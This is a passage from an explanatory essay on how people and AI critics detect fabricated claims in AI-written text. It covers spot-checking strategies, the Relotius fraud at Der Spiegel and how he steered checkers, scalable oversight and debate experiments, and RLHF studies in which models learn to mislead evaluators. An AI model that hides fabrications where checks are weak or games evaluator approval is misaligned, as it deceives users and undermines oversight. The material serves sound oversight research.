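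### Thirty easy checks

Suppose a reader looks up 30 of the briefing's 100 claims, all from the 40 that are easiest to check. If the three fabrications are among the other 60, the reader will catch none of them. A reader who looked up 30 claims chosen at random would have a 66 percent chance of catching at least one.

The fabrications could easily all be among the harder 60. The easiest claims to settle are those like the date of a military standard, which is printed on its cover. To reject claim 47, the reader needs a reasonably complete list of Harold Dodge's publications. A search for the Halvorsen Commission finds nothing, but the reader then has to decide whether the commission is fictitious or merely obscure. The survey of 212 factories has no name to search for.

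Checking easy claims works worse than checking random ones only to the extent that false claims are harder to look up than true ones. If the fabrications were equally likely to be anywhere in the briefing, 30 easy checks would catch at least one 66 percent of the time, the same as 30 random checks. If all three were among the easiest 40 claims, the easy checks would catch at least one 99 percent of the time.

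A reader who doesn't notice that they checked only easy claims will be too reassured when those claims hold up. If one briefing in five is faulty, as in the earlier example, finding no errors in thirty randomly chosen claims would lower the chance that this one is faulty from 20 percent to about 8 percent. But if the fabrications are always among the harder claims, finding no errors in thirty easy ones leaves the chance at 20 percent.

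None of the studies above recorded how hard each claim was to look up, so the preference for easy claims is an inference from how little time people spend checking. Ryser and colleagues' respondents also described some contrary habits, such as skipping simple facts and checking answers on unfamiliar subjects. But someone who decides to check an answer on an unfamiliar subject still has to choose which of its claims to look up.

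### Where sources are thin

Fabrications can collect in claims that are hard to check, even if no one intends it. A famous fact probably appears many times in a model's training data, and a model that searches the web will find it on many pages. When sources are scarce, the model has less to draw on but can still write a fluent sentence, and a reader has few sources to check it against.

For example, the AI note-taker recorded an aspirin allergy when the answer was inaudible, and a clinician who replayed the recording to check would not be able to hear it either.

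Limited evidence suggests that errors become more common as facts become rarer. Min and colleagues found more errors in biographies of obscure people, but they checked them against Wikipedia, which usually has less information on such people, so some of the extra errors may have been true statements. The models they tested also date from 2023, and many newer systems search the web before answering. The referendum service's trouble with open web search fits the pattern too, but that trouble was with poor sources, which can still support true claims.

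Fabricated references are an important exception, because models invent them even though a reference is one of the easiest things in a text to look up. References also make up most of the fabrications researchers have counted. These counts have the same bias as a reader who checks what is easy, so they don't measure how many fabrications there are in claims that are harder to check.

### How human liars mix truth and falsehood

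People who lie have a reason to put their falsehoods where others can't check them, unlike a language model that runs out of sources. They also tend to surround their lies with truth. In *A Qualitative Study of Truthful, Deceptive, and Mixed Interactions*, Cacuci, Masip and Visu-Petra (2026) had 30 Romanians keep a diary of their conversations for up to two weeks. Of the 223 lies the participants described, 191 came from conversations in which they also said something true. A single true remark was enough for a conversation to count, so the high share is not very surprising.

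*When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) examined statements that mix truth and lies. More than 1,000 people wrote a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a job interview or a car accident, and a version altered to gain some advantage. They then marked the lies in the altered version. The study collected 2,088 statements in all. The deceptive ones were typically about two-thirds true, and the writers drew the lies largely from their own past experiences. A language model trained to tell the two kinds of statement apart was right 64 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Loconte and Kleinberg think the task was difficult because the altered accounts so closely resembled the true ones.

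Surrounding a lie with truth does not seem to improve the lie itself. Verigin, Meijer and Vrij (2020), in *Embedding lies into truthful stories does not affect their quality*, collected statements from 111 people, some wholly true, some wholly invented and some true except for one part. The invented part was no richer in detail when the rest of the story was true. Together, the two studies suggest that mixed accounts are hard to catch because the true parts dilute the evidence, so someone judging the whole account is likely to miss a lie that is no more convincing than any other. Even so, Loconte and Kleinberg describe a follow-up experiment in which comparing a suspect passage with a truthful baseline did not improve detection.

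Another approach looks at which details liars leave out. A liar who expects an investigator to check details such as a card payment or a meeting with a named person will avoid giving them. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, tested this idea on 38 people who wrote truthfully or falsely about what they had done during a recent half-hour. Liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers, but about as many uncheckable ones. Classifying the writers by their number of checkable details was correct for 79 percent of them, compared with 71 percent using the ratio of checkable to uncheckable details and 63 percent using the total number of details. In a group of 38, the gap between 79 and 63 percent is only six people, so the exact rates are uncertain.

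The verifiability approach, which treats checkable details as a sign of honesty, is a poor guide to AI-written text. It works on people because liars expect someone to check and so avoid such details, but a language model that invents a reference may supply authors, a year and page numbers, all of which are easy to look up. A reader who has learned from dealing with people to trust precise, checkable details will trust that reference more than they should.

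### Real institutions and invented people

AI-written falsehoods can also mix real and invented details within a single attribution. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to verify misleading news articles written by seven language models. In the articles that the models made up from scratch, the real names were mostly of institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, and the invented names were mostly of people, such as experts and press contacts. A checker who looks up the institution will confirm that it exists, but looking up the person is less conclusive because many real employees leave little trace online. How authoritative an article's sources looked also had little to do with how many of its claims the evidence supported. These articles were deliberate falsehoods, so accidental fabrications may follow a different pattern.

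Huang and colleagues also found that checking the articles cost 12.4 times as much as writing them. An AI agent with web search checked each article for an average of 17.9 US cents, while writing one cost 1.45 cents. The ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article, mostly because the price of writing varied. Writing cost as little as 0.13 cents, whereas checking always cost between 15 and 22 cents. About two-thirds of the checking cost was for web searches.

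Eighteen cents is still very little compared with the wages of a human fact-checker. The more serious limit was that the agent could search only public information, so more searches would not have settled claims that required an expert or unpublished data.

### How a reporter got past Der Spiegel's checkers

The German news magazine Der Spiegel has one of the largest fact-checking departments in journalism, with about 80 staff, about 50 of whom verify articles. Even so, the reporter Claas Relotius published invented material there for years. He wrote or contributed to about 60 pieces for the magazine and its website, and nearly all were wrong in places or entirely false, according to Brigitte Fehrle in *The Relotius Scandal*. Fehrle, a journalist from outside the magazine, investigated the affair with two of its editors. Their final report, Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), describes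 how he got past the checkers. Relotius declined to speak to the investigators, so the account relies on colleagues and documents.

He influenced which claims the checkers looked at. He would ask them to recheck a minor point he claimed to be unsure about, then tell them not to look up another because he had it from the local police. When a detail was contradictory or impossible to verify, he said he had seen it himself or had read it in files on site. Fehrle adds that he set his stories in places few colleagues could visit, such as war zones and prisons. In several cases he tried to stop the magazine from publishing his work in English, where the people he described could more easily have read it.

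The department's rules required less checking of descriptions of places and social settings in reportage, which helped Relotius because he specialised in that genre. Lucas Graves, of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, said that checks like Der Spiegel's can find inaccuracies but aren't designed to catch deliberate fabrication (Bangor Daily News, 2018). When a colleague raised doubts about one of Relotius's stories, the checker responsible for it replied that he handled only normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

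Some claims were hard to check, but the department also missed many errors it could have found. A single checker handled Relotius's section, whatever a story's country or subject, and he rarely consulted the department's specialists. In 2015, a reader found mistakes in one of the stories with a simple Google search and wrote to the editors, but apparently never got an answer. The department's managers later concluded that very careful work could have exposed the fabrications, but only if the checkers had doubted Relotius's assurances.

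The colleague with doubts was Juan Moreno, who had written a story with Relotius about migrants and an armed group at the US border with Mexico. Moreno travelled to the United States and filmed two men who appeared in Relotius's part of the story. Both said they didn't know Relotius, and one showed that his hands did not have the tattoos Relotius had described. The magazine could have found much of the evidence from its office in Hamburg. Before he travelled, Moreno had found a New York Times article that gave Relotius's main character a different surname. The commission noted that the magazine could have contacted the man through his Instagram profile or called the photographer who had taken his picture.

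### Why unpredictable checks help

Relotius could plan around the checkers because he knew what they would accept. Game theorists study such situations with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to inspect. If the inspector always checks, the other player gains nothing by breaking the rule, so the checks soon look like wasted effort. But once the inspector stops checking, the other player can gain by breaking it again. Each player therefore does best to be somewhat unpredictable.

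Suppose an author gains g if a fabricated claim gets through and loses L if the checker catches it. The checker examines the claim with probability q and has sensitivity s, so the chance of catching it is q × s. Fabricating pays on average only if

q × s < g / (g + L)

If the penalty for getting caught is nine times what the author stands to gain, fabricating a claim loses on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10 percent. A checker who examines 30 of 100 claims at random and recognises half of the false ones among them has a 15 percent chance of catching any particular fabrication, which is above that threshold. But if the author knows that the checker only looks at the 40 easiest claims, they can fabricate any of the other 60 without risk, however severe the penalty.

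Random selection also helps when nobody intends to deceive. Someone with time to check 30 of 100 claims can give each one a 30 percent chance of selection. Any other way of spreading the 30 checks gives some claims a lower chance, and the fabrications might be among them. The checker may have good reason to favour riskier claims, but every claim should have some chance of selection. Deterrence works only on an author who can anticipate the check. A model writing a single briefing would not normally have information about its reader's checking habits, although training could make it more accurate on easy claims than on others if evaluators always checked the same easy claims and so penalised errors only there.

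The Spiegel commission proposed a check of this kind. Each Wednesday, a random number generator would choose a page of the next issue, and the checkers would examine the story on it more thoroughly than usual, asking the author for notes, photographs, recordings and the contact details of the people in the story. The commission reasoned that someone like Relotius would then know he would eventually be caught. If each issue contained 40 stories of equal length, an author who published 60 stories would have a 78 percent chance of facing at least one such check. Choosing by page would make long pieces, such as reportages, more likely to be checked.

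The extra evidence matters as much as the random draw. The usual check accepted a reporter's own observations, so it would almost never catch an invented scene, and repeating it on randomly chosen stories would have helped little. Fehrle writes that the magazine later required reporters to document their research more fully, but she does not say whether it adopted the weekly draw.

If no available evidence can settle a claim, s is zero, so q × s is also zero, even if the checker examines every claim. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, participants reached a verdict on 133 claims and judged 15 of them unverifiable. In the briefing, a random draw might well select the survey of 212 factories, but a fruitless search would not prove that nobody carried it out. A reporter can hand over notes and telephone numbers, but a model that made up the survey has no such records. The check proposed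 at Der Spiegel had to make an exception for passages based on confidential sources, where the commission could only advise checkers to read especially critically and report any doubts to the head of the section.

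## How well do people judge a model that is usually right?

A checker who can't tell from the evidence whether a claim is true can rely on the author's record, as Der Spiegel's checkers did with Relotius. If an AI model is right 75 percent of the time, a checker who accepts every answer will also be right 75 percent of the time. Examining the answers helps only if people then judge more than 75 percent of them correctly, and in several experiments they didn't.

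### Supervising a model that knows more

These experiments come from research on scalable oversight, where researchers can't tell whether supervision worked unless someone knows the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature.

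Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. Some answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, many of which need specialised knowledge. Others had five minutes to answer each question about a roughly 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. The table shows the share of correct answers.

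| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. However, the results for each task come from only four people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for scoring too well without help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real supervisors would not.

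Access to the model made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check.

### Judging or deferring?

Participants in that experiment thought cross-examining the model had helped. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations and found little sign that it had on the exam questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

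Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows how well this could work. The exam questions had four options, so someone who scores 57 percent alone might know 43 percent of the answers and guess the others. If that person instead accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57 percent of the time, their score will be

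0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755

The actual score was 0.754. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always recognize when they know the answer, and that the model does equally well on questions they can answer and questions they can't. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72 percent, but the actual score was 77 percent. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story, so some of their success on these questions may have come from real checking.

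The message counts are weak evidence on their own because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. But if the explanation is right, human supervision will help less as models improve, since its benefit depends on people knowing answers the model gets wrong.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people knew little about the topics. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants read in the instructions that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

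Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then questioned the model freely and gave a new estimate. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each option.

Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it, but people would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer. People who had read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others scored 69 percent, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

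The arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model. On average, the odds that they gave its answer roughly tripled during the experiment, but rose fivefold among people who had not read the arguments. Those who had read them were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall, their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's, probably because high confidence in the model was justified on three questions out of four.

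Each person had one question that the model got wrong, making 192 such cases. People reached the right answer in 72 of them (38 percent). In 20 of those 72, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, though it had got the question wrong when the researchers tested it. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Skilful questioning therefore corrected about a fifth of the 192 errors. It would probably work less well on a model that gave the same false answer every time.

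### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

The participants in the first experiment could not look anything up. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The freelancers estimated the probability of each option, read a long answer by OpenAI's GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time.

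The freelancers scored 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it, so their research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. It also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though by the end the odds they gave to its answer had grown by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the 39 freelancers who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

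Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases that could affect such judgements. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contradictory information. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Truth bias can lead readers to accept a statement on first reading, while confirmation bias affects how they later search for and interpret evidence.

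The freelancers may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, but GPT-4's answer also included an explanation of the opening words, which were the same in both. Someone who looked up the opening would have confirmed a true claim without learning anything about which sentence to choose. One of GPT-4's suggested research questions was about that opening. Experts thought only about 40 percent of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

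The experiment does not prove that confirmation bias was the cause, because everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. Confidence in a wrong answer could also have risen because the online sources were misleading or hard for a non-expert to interpret. Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer, and they also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50 and 58 percent. The group was too small to show whether people research better without seeing an answer first, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random.

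### Do a model's explanations expose its errors?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied whether a model's justification for an answer helps people tell whether the answer is right. They call this property error verifiability. To measure it, they compare verdicts on the answer alone with verdicts on the answer and its justification together. They sort the answers into four groups, according to whether each answer is right and whether the verdict without the justification was correct. The score is

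v = (R₁ + R₀ + W₁ + W₀) / 4

R stands for right answers and W for wrong ones. The subscript is 1 if the verdict without the justification was correct and 0 if not. Each term is the share of correct verdicts in that group after judges have seen the justification. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a judge who accepts everything will be correct 90 percent of the time but will score only 0.5 on this measure, because wrong answers make up half of the score.

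In the human part of the study, 19 university students judged answers to competition-level maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The students' verdicts were correct 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the justification. The gap is about four verdicts out of 150, so the justifications may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that they improved it.

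The other results come from AI judges. Zhu and colleagues tested two small models at several stages of training and found that they became much more accurate without becoming easier to check. After a stage that trained the models on preferences between pairs of answers, AI judges became worse at spotting one model's errors in school-level maths. Among wrong answers that the judges had accepted without a justification, the share they caught after reading the justification fell from 72 to 60 percent. More accurate models also tended to be less verifiable.

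Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training removes signs of error by making wrong answers more fluent. But stronger models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, and the score only partly corrects for this.

Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style or a less confident tone did not reliably help. On factual questions, it worked better to have a stronger model check the individual claims in a justification and mark the doubtful ones. In one test on exam questions, judges caught 51 percent of the hard-to-spot wrong answers with this help, up from 29 percent.

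### A verdict on one answer is not a search for errors

Most of these experiments asked people whether an answer was right, not whether each statement in it was true. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, someone who picked the right option got full credit even if they believed an invented detail in the model's explanation. The results therefore don't measure how well people detect fabricated claims in a mostly accurate text.

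People might do worse on a text like the briefing, where errors are much rarer than one in four and nobody has warned the reader to expect them. But some fabricated claims, such as claim 47 about Harold Dodge's book, are easier to check than a question of contract law because they require no expertise.

These experiments also provide little evidence about professionals who check work in their own field. Some of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had medical or legal experience. That experience made no significant difference to their overall results, but it would have been relevant to only some of the questions.

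### What training on approval rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's approval, can reward fabrications that evaluators miss. Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluators approve 60 percent of answers that admit to lacking a source, 80 percent of answers with a fabricated citation they don't notice, and 10 percent of answers with one they do notice. An evaluator who opens two of an answer's twelve citations and recognises half of the fabrications they examine will notice a single fabricated citation about 8 percent of the time. Evaluators then approve 74 percent of the answers with a fabricated citation, so training favours these over the honest answers. Training would favour the honest answers only if evaluators noticed more than 29 percent of the fabrications.

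*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. The researchers trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the output from before and after training. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests on it.

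For the stories, Wen and colleagues took the training reward from a model that imitated human judgements. They tried one version based on judgements of similar answers and another based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For the programs, they based the reward on passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had usually relied on such tests.

| Task and source of reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before training | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After |
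|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. The researchers also warned that developers who spot-check a model's output might not notice the problem, because the output could mislead them too.

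Later work has cast doubt on these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found problems that the original paper had not mentioned. The reward model for the story task was never given the story. The model being trained was given only the opening, which was too little to answer about 87 percent of the questions. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

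Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, which was based on chatbot users' preferences. They gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, among other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain the models in the other two settings.

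According to the critique, Wen's team defended the limited information as part of a realistic design. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor its evaluator has the facts. An evaluator who never opens a citation is in much the same position when judging it, even if they have checked the rest of the answer carefully.

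Mistaken judgements can also be hard to detect once they are in the training data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91 percent of the 200 swaps. This suggests that asking evaluators to explain their choices is a poor way to catch mistakes. The figure does not estimate how many labels are wrong, because nobody swaps evaluators' choices in real training.

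In a separate test, Wu reversed some of the preferences used to train reward models, which score answers during RLHF. Reversing 10 percent of them lowered a small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. With half reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, even though the top score still rose as the number of answers grew.

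The effect also depended on which preferences were wrong. Reversing the 30 percent of preferences with the clearest difference between the two answers left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing the 30 percent with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. If two answers differ only in one fabricated detail, an evaluator who hasn't checked that detail will probably find it hard to choose between them.

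## Can a critic or an opponent point the human to the false claim?

A reader who can't check everything may still catch a fabrication if someone else finds it first. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware fee dispute, the opposing lawyers reported the fictitious citations. They had a reason to look for faults, and the judge could concentrate on the passages they named. Researchers have tried to create the same arrangement with AI models. Some use a critic model that points out possible faults in another model's output. Others use debate, in which two parties argue for opposing answers before a judge.

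### One well-chosen check

Suppose an opponent is rewarded for exposing a fabrication in the 100-claim briefing and penalized for challenging a true claim. The opponent names claim 47, and the reader looks for Harold Dodge's book and finds that it doesn't exist. The reader has found a fabrication with one check, whereas choosing claims at random would take 63 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

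To remove all three fabrications, the reader can correct each one and ask the opponent for another challenge. The fourth challenge will target a true claim, which shows that the opponent has no false ones left to challenge. This takes four checks, whereas a random sample needs 99 for a 95 percent chance of finding all three.

This example assumes that the opponent knows where every fabrication is and that the reader recognises each one. More realistically, the critic flags only some of the fabrications. The share it flags, or recall, has the same effect on detection as the share of claims that a random checker examines. For a reader of given sensitivity, a critic with 60 percent recall is as effective at exposing fabrications as 60 random checks of the briefing. On average, it flags 1.8 of the three fabrications. If it also flags four true claims, the reader has about six claims to look up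 instead of 60.

A critic that flagged all 100 claims would have perfect recall but save the reader no work, so precision, the share of flags that are correct, also matters.

A critic can also make a clean result more informative. Suppose again that 20 percent of briefings contain three fabrications each. If the critic's misses are independent, it overlooks all three 6.4 percent of the time. If a reader looks up every flagged claim without error and finds them all true, the chance that the briefing is faulty falls from 20 percent to about 1.6 percent. Ten clean random checks lower it only to 15 percent.

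### Early critics and their invented faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw up to eight criticisms written by a model found about 50 percent more faults than people who worked alone.

Many of the extra faults were minor, so a more useful measure is how often people found the misleading flaws that writers had deliberately put in some of the summaries. People found 27 percent of these flaws alone and 45 percent with the critic, so they still missed more than half with help. The writers judged 71 percent of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73 percent when they didn't, so the extra finds did not come from accepting whatever the model suggested. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could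 sometimes identify a poor summary without being able to describe what was wrong with it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes criticisms of code, and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review.

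The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, reviewers who saw its criticism gave the answer a much lower rating in 24 percent of cases. Second reviewers without a critic did so for 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The two sets of answers are not equivalent because CriticGPT had selected the first as suspicious, though selecting suspicious answers is much of a critic's purpose.

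CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and it did so more often than human reviewers. In general, critics that made more claims caught more real bugs and invented more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating many criticisms of the same program and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

The predicted rating is another model's estimate of how highly people would rate the criticism. A larger λ favours longer lists, which catch more bugs but also include more invented ones. The team did not know which setting would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's list caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and passed on fewer invented ones, so a human check on the critic seems worthwhile. An invented fault could lead someone correcting a briefing to delete a true claim.

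### What recent critics catch

More recent tests have used whole scientific papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 to find mistakes in published AI research. One pass lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that disagree with a table, and a second pass removes likely false alarms. The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. They measured recall by planting 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0 percent of them, with rates of 66.7 percent for mistakes in mathematics and 55.9 percent for those in the text.

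The precision figure would probably be lower for a text with few errors. The checker raised 53 false alarms in the 60 papers, or about 0.9 per paper. Suppose it raised false alarms at the same rate on briefings and caught 60 percent of the fabrications. In a briefing with three fabrications, about 67 percent of its flags would be correct. With one fabrication, about 40 percent would be correct, and with none, every flag would be wrong. As AI-written texts become more accurate, readers may see mostly false alarms and start to ignore the flags, unless the critics also become more precise.

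One of the confirmed mistakes resembles a fabricated detail. A paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs of items when it was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training. It could reject claim 47 in the same way only if its training happened to cover what Dodge had published. A critic with a search tool would have a better chance.

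Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, altering some statements and deleting important information elsewhere. Eleven AI systems then reviewed the papers. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. These systems ran between March and June 2026, so newer ones may do better. Litvak cites a similar test across eight fields of science in which the best system found 71.6 percent of the errors.

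GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it found. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real problems in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. An AI model matched the comments to the planted errors, and only some of its results were checked by hand.

Running the same model again did not uncover more errors, but combining different systems did. Together, the eleven systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. If each system's misses had been unrelated to the others', the chance of even one error escaping all eleven would have been less than 2 percent. Missing deletions matters less for catching fabrications, because a fabricated claim is present in the text. However, the result shows that several critics can agree and still be wrong, because they may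 all have the same weakness.

### Did the critic find the right fault?

A critic may reject a faulty answer for a bad reason and still get full credit if only its verdict is scored. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets that can reveal such cases. They contain long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban that experts either confirmed or marked with specific errors. In the science dataset, experts revised many of the faulty solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, and recorded the step where each solution first goes wrong.

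Another of the datasets is closer to a test of individual claims. It contains 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, and at least two experts judged every sentence. In the surgical arguments, both experts faulted 598 of the 2,383 sentences and only one faulted another 479, so they disagreed about 44 percent of the sentences that either of them faulted. Some of a critic's apparent false alarms could therefore be points on which experts disagree. The dataset also has far more errors than a typical mixed output, because half of the arguments defend the wrong answer.

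### How a debate narrows the question

A reader who knows little about the subject may not be able to tell when a critic's objection is false. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting an opposing model answer the objection. Two AI models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model said the most true and useful things, and each model is trained to win.

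"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to settle the passport question, without hearing about beaches, prices or the weather. If both sides have chosen their strongest points, the answer is evidence about which destination is better overall.

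A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Suppose a debater called Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. She must also state how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, names a faulty half, and Alice has to divide it in the same way. After about 20 divisions a single number remains, so the judge tests whether one number is prime instead of testing a million.

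In theory, perfect debaters can lead a judge limited to polynomial time to the right answer to any question in the class PSPACE. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including many that seem to require far more time than the judge has.

The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge that applies its rule correctly. For human judges, the proposal depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regarded as a question for experiments. Bob must also know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and he might have to count the primes himself to find out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the original theory let the honest side simulate an exponential number of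 steps. They designed versions in which a polynomial number is enough, even if the dishonest side can do exponentially more work.

### How well people judge debates

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The table gives results for human judges from three papers: *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

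| Study | Debaters and advisers | Judges correct after consultancy | Judges correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

In the first two studies, the questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, and the debaters could show them exact quotations. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges saw an average of 3.5 percent of the story, so a small amount of well-chosen evidence was often enough.

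The judges still got about 24 of the 154 debates wrong. In 46 percent of these, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. A quarter ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In 38 percent, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it, so the judge's sensitivity can still limit accuracy even when someone points to the right evidence.

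GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It often repeated itself and quoted less than half as much of the story as people did. With GPT-4 arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Khan and colleagues had more success with a newer model. They generated several arguments at a time and used the most persuasive one. Judges were wrong in 12 percent of debates and 22 percent of consultancies. In tests with AI judges, the judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

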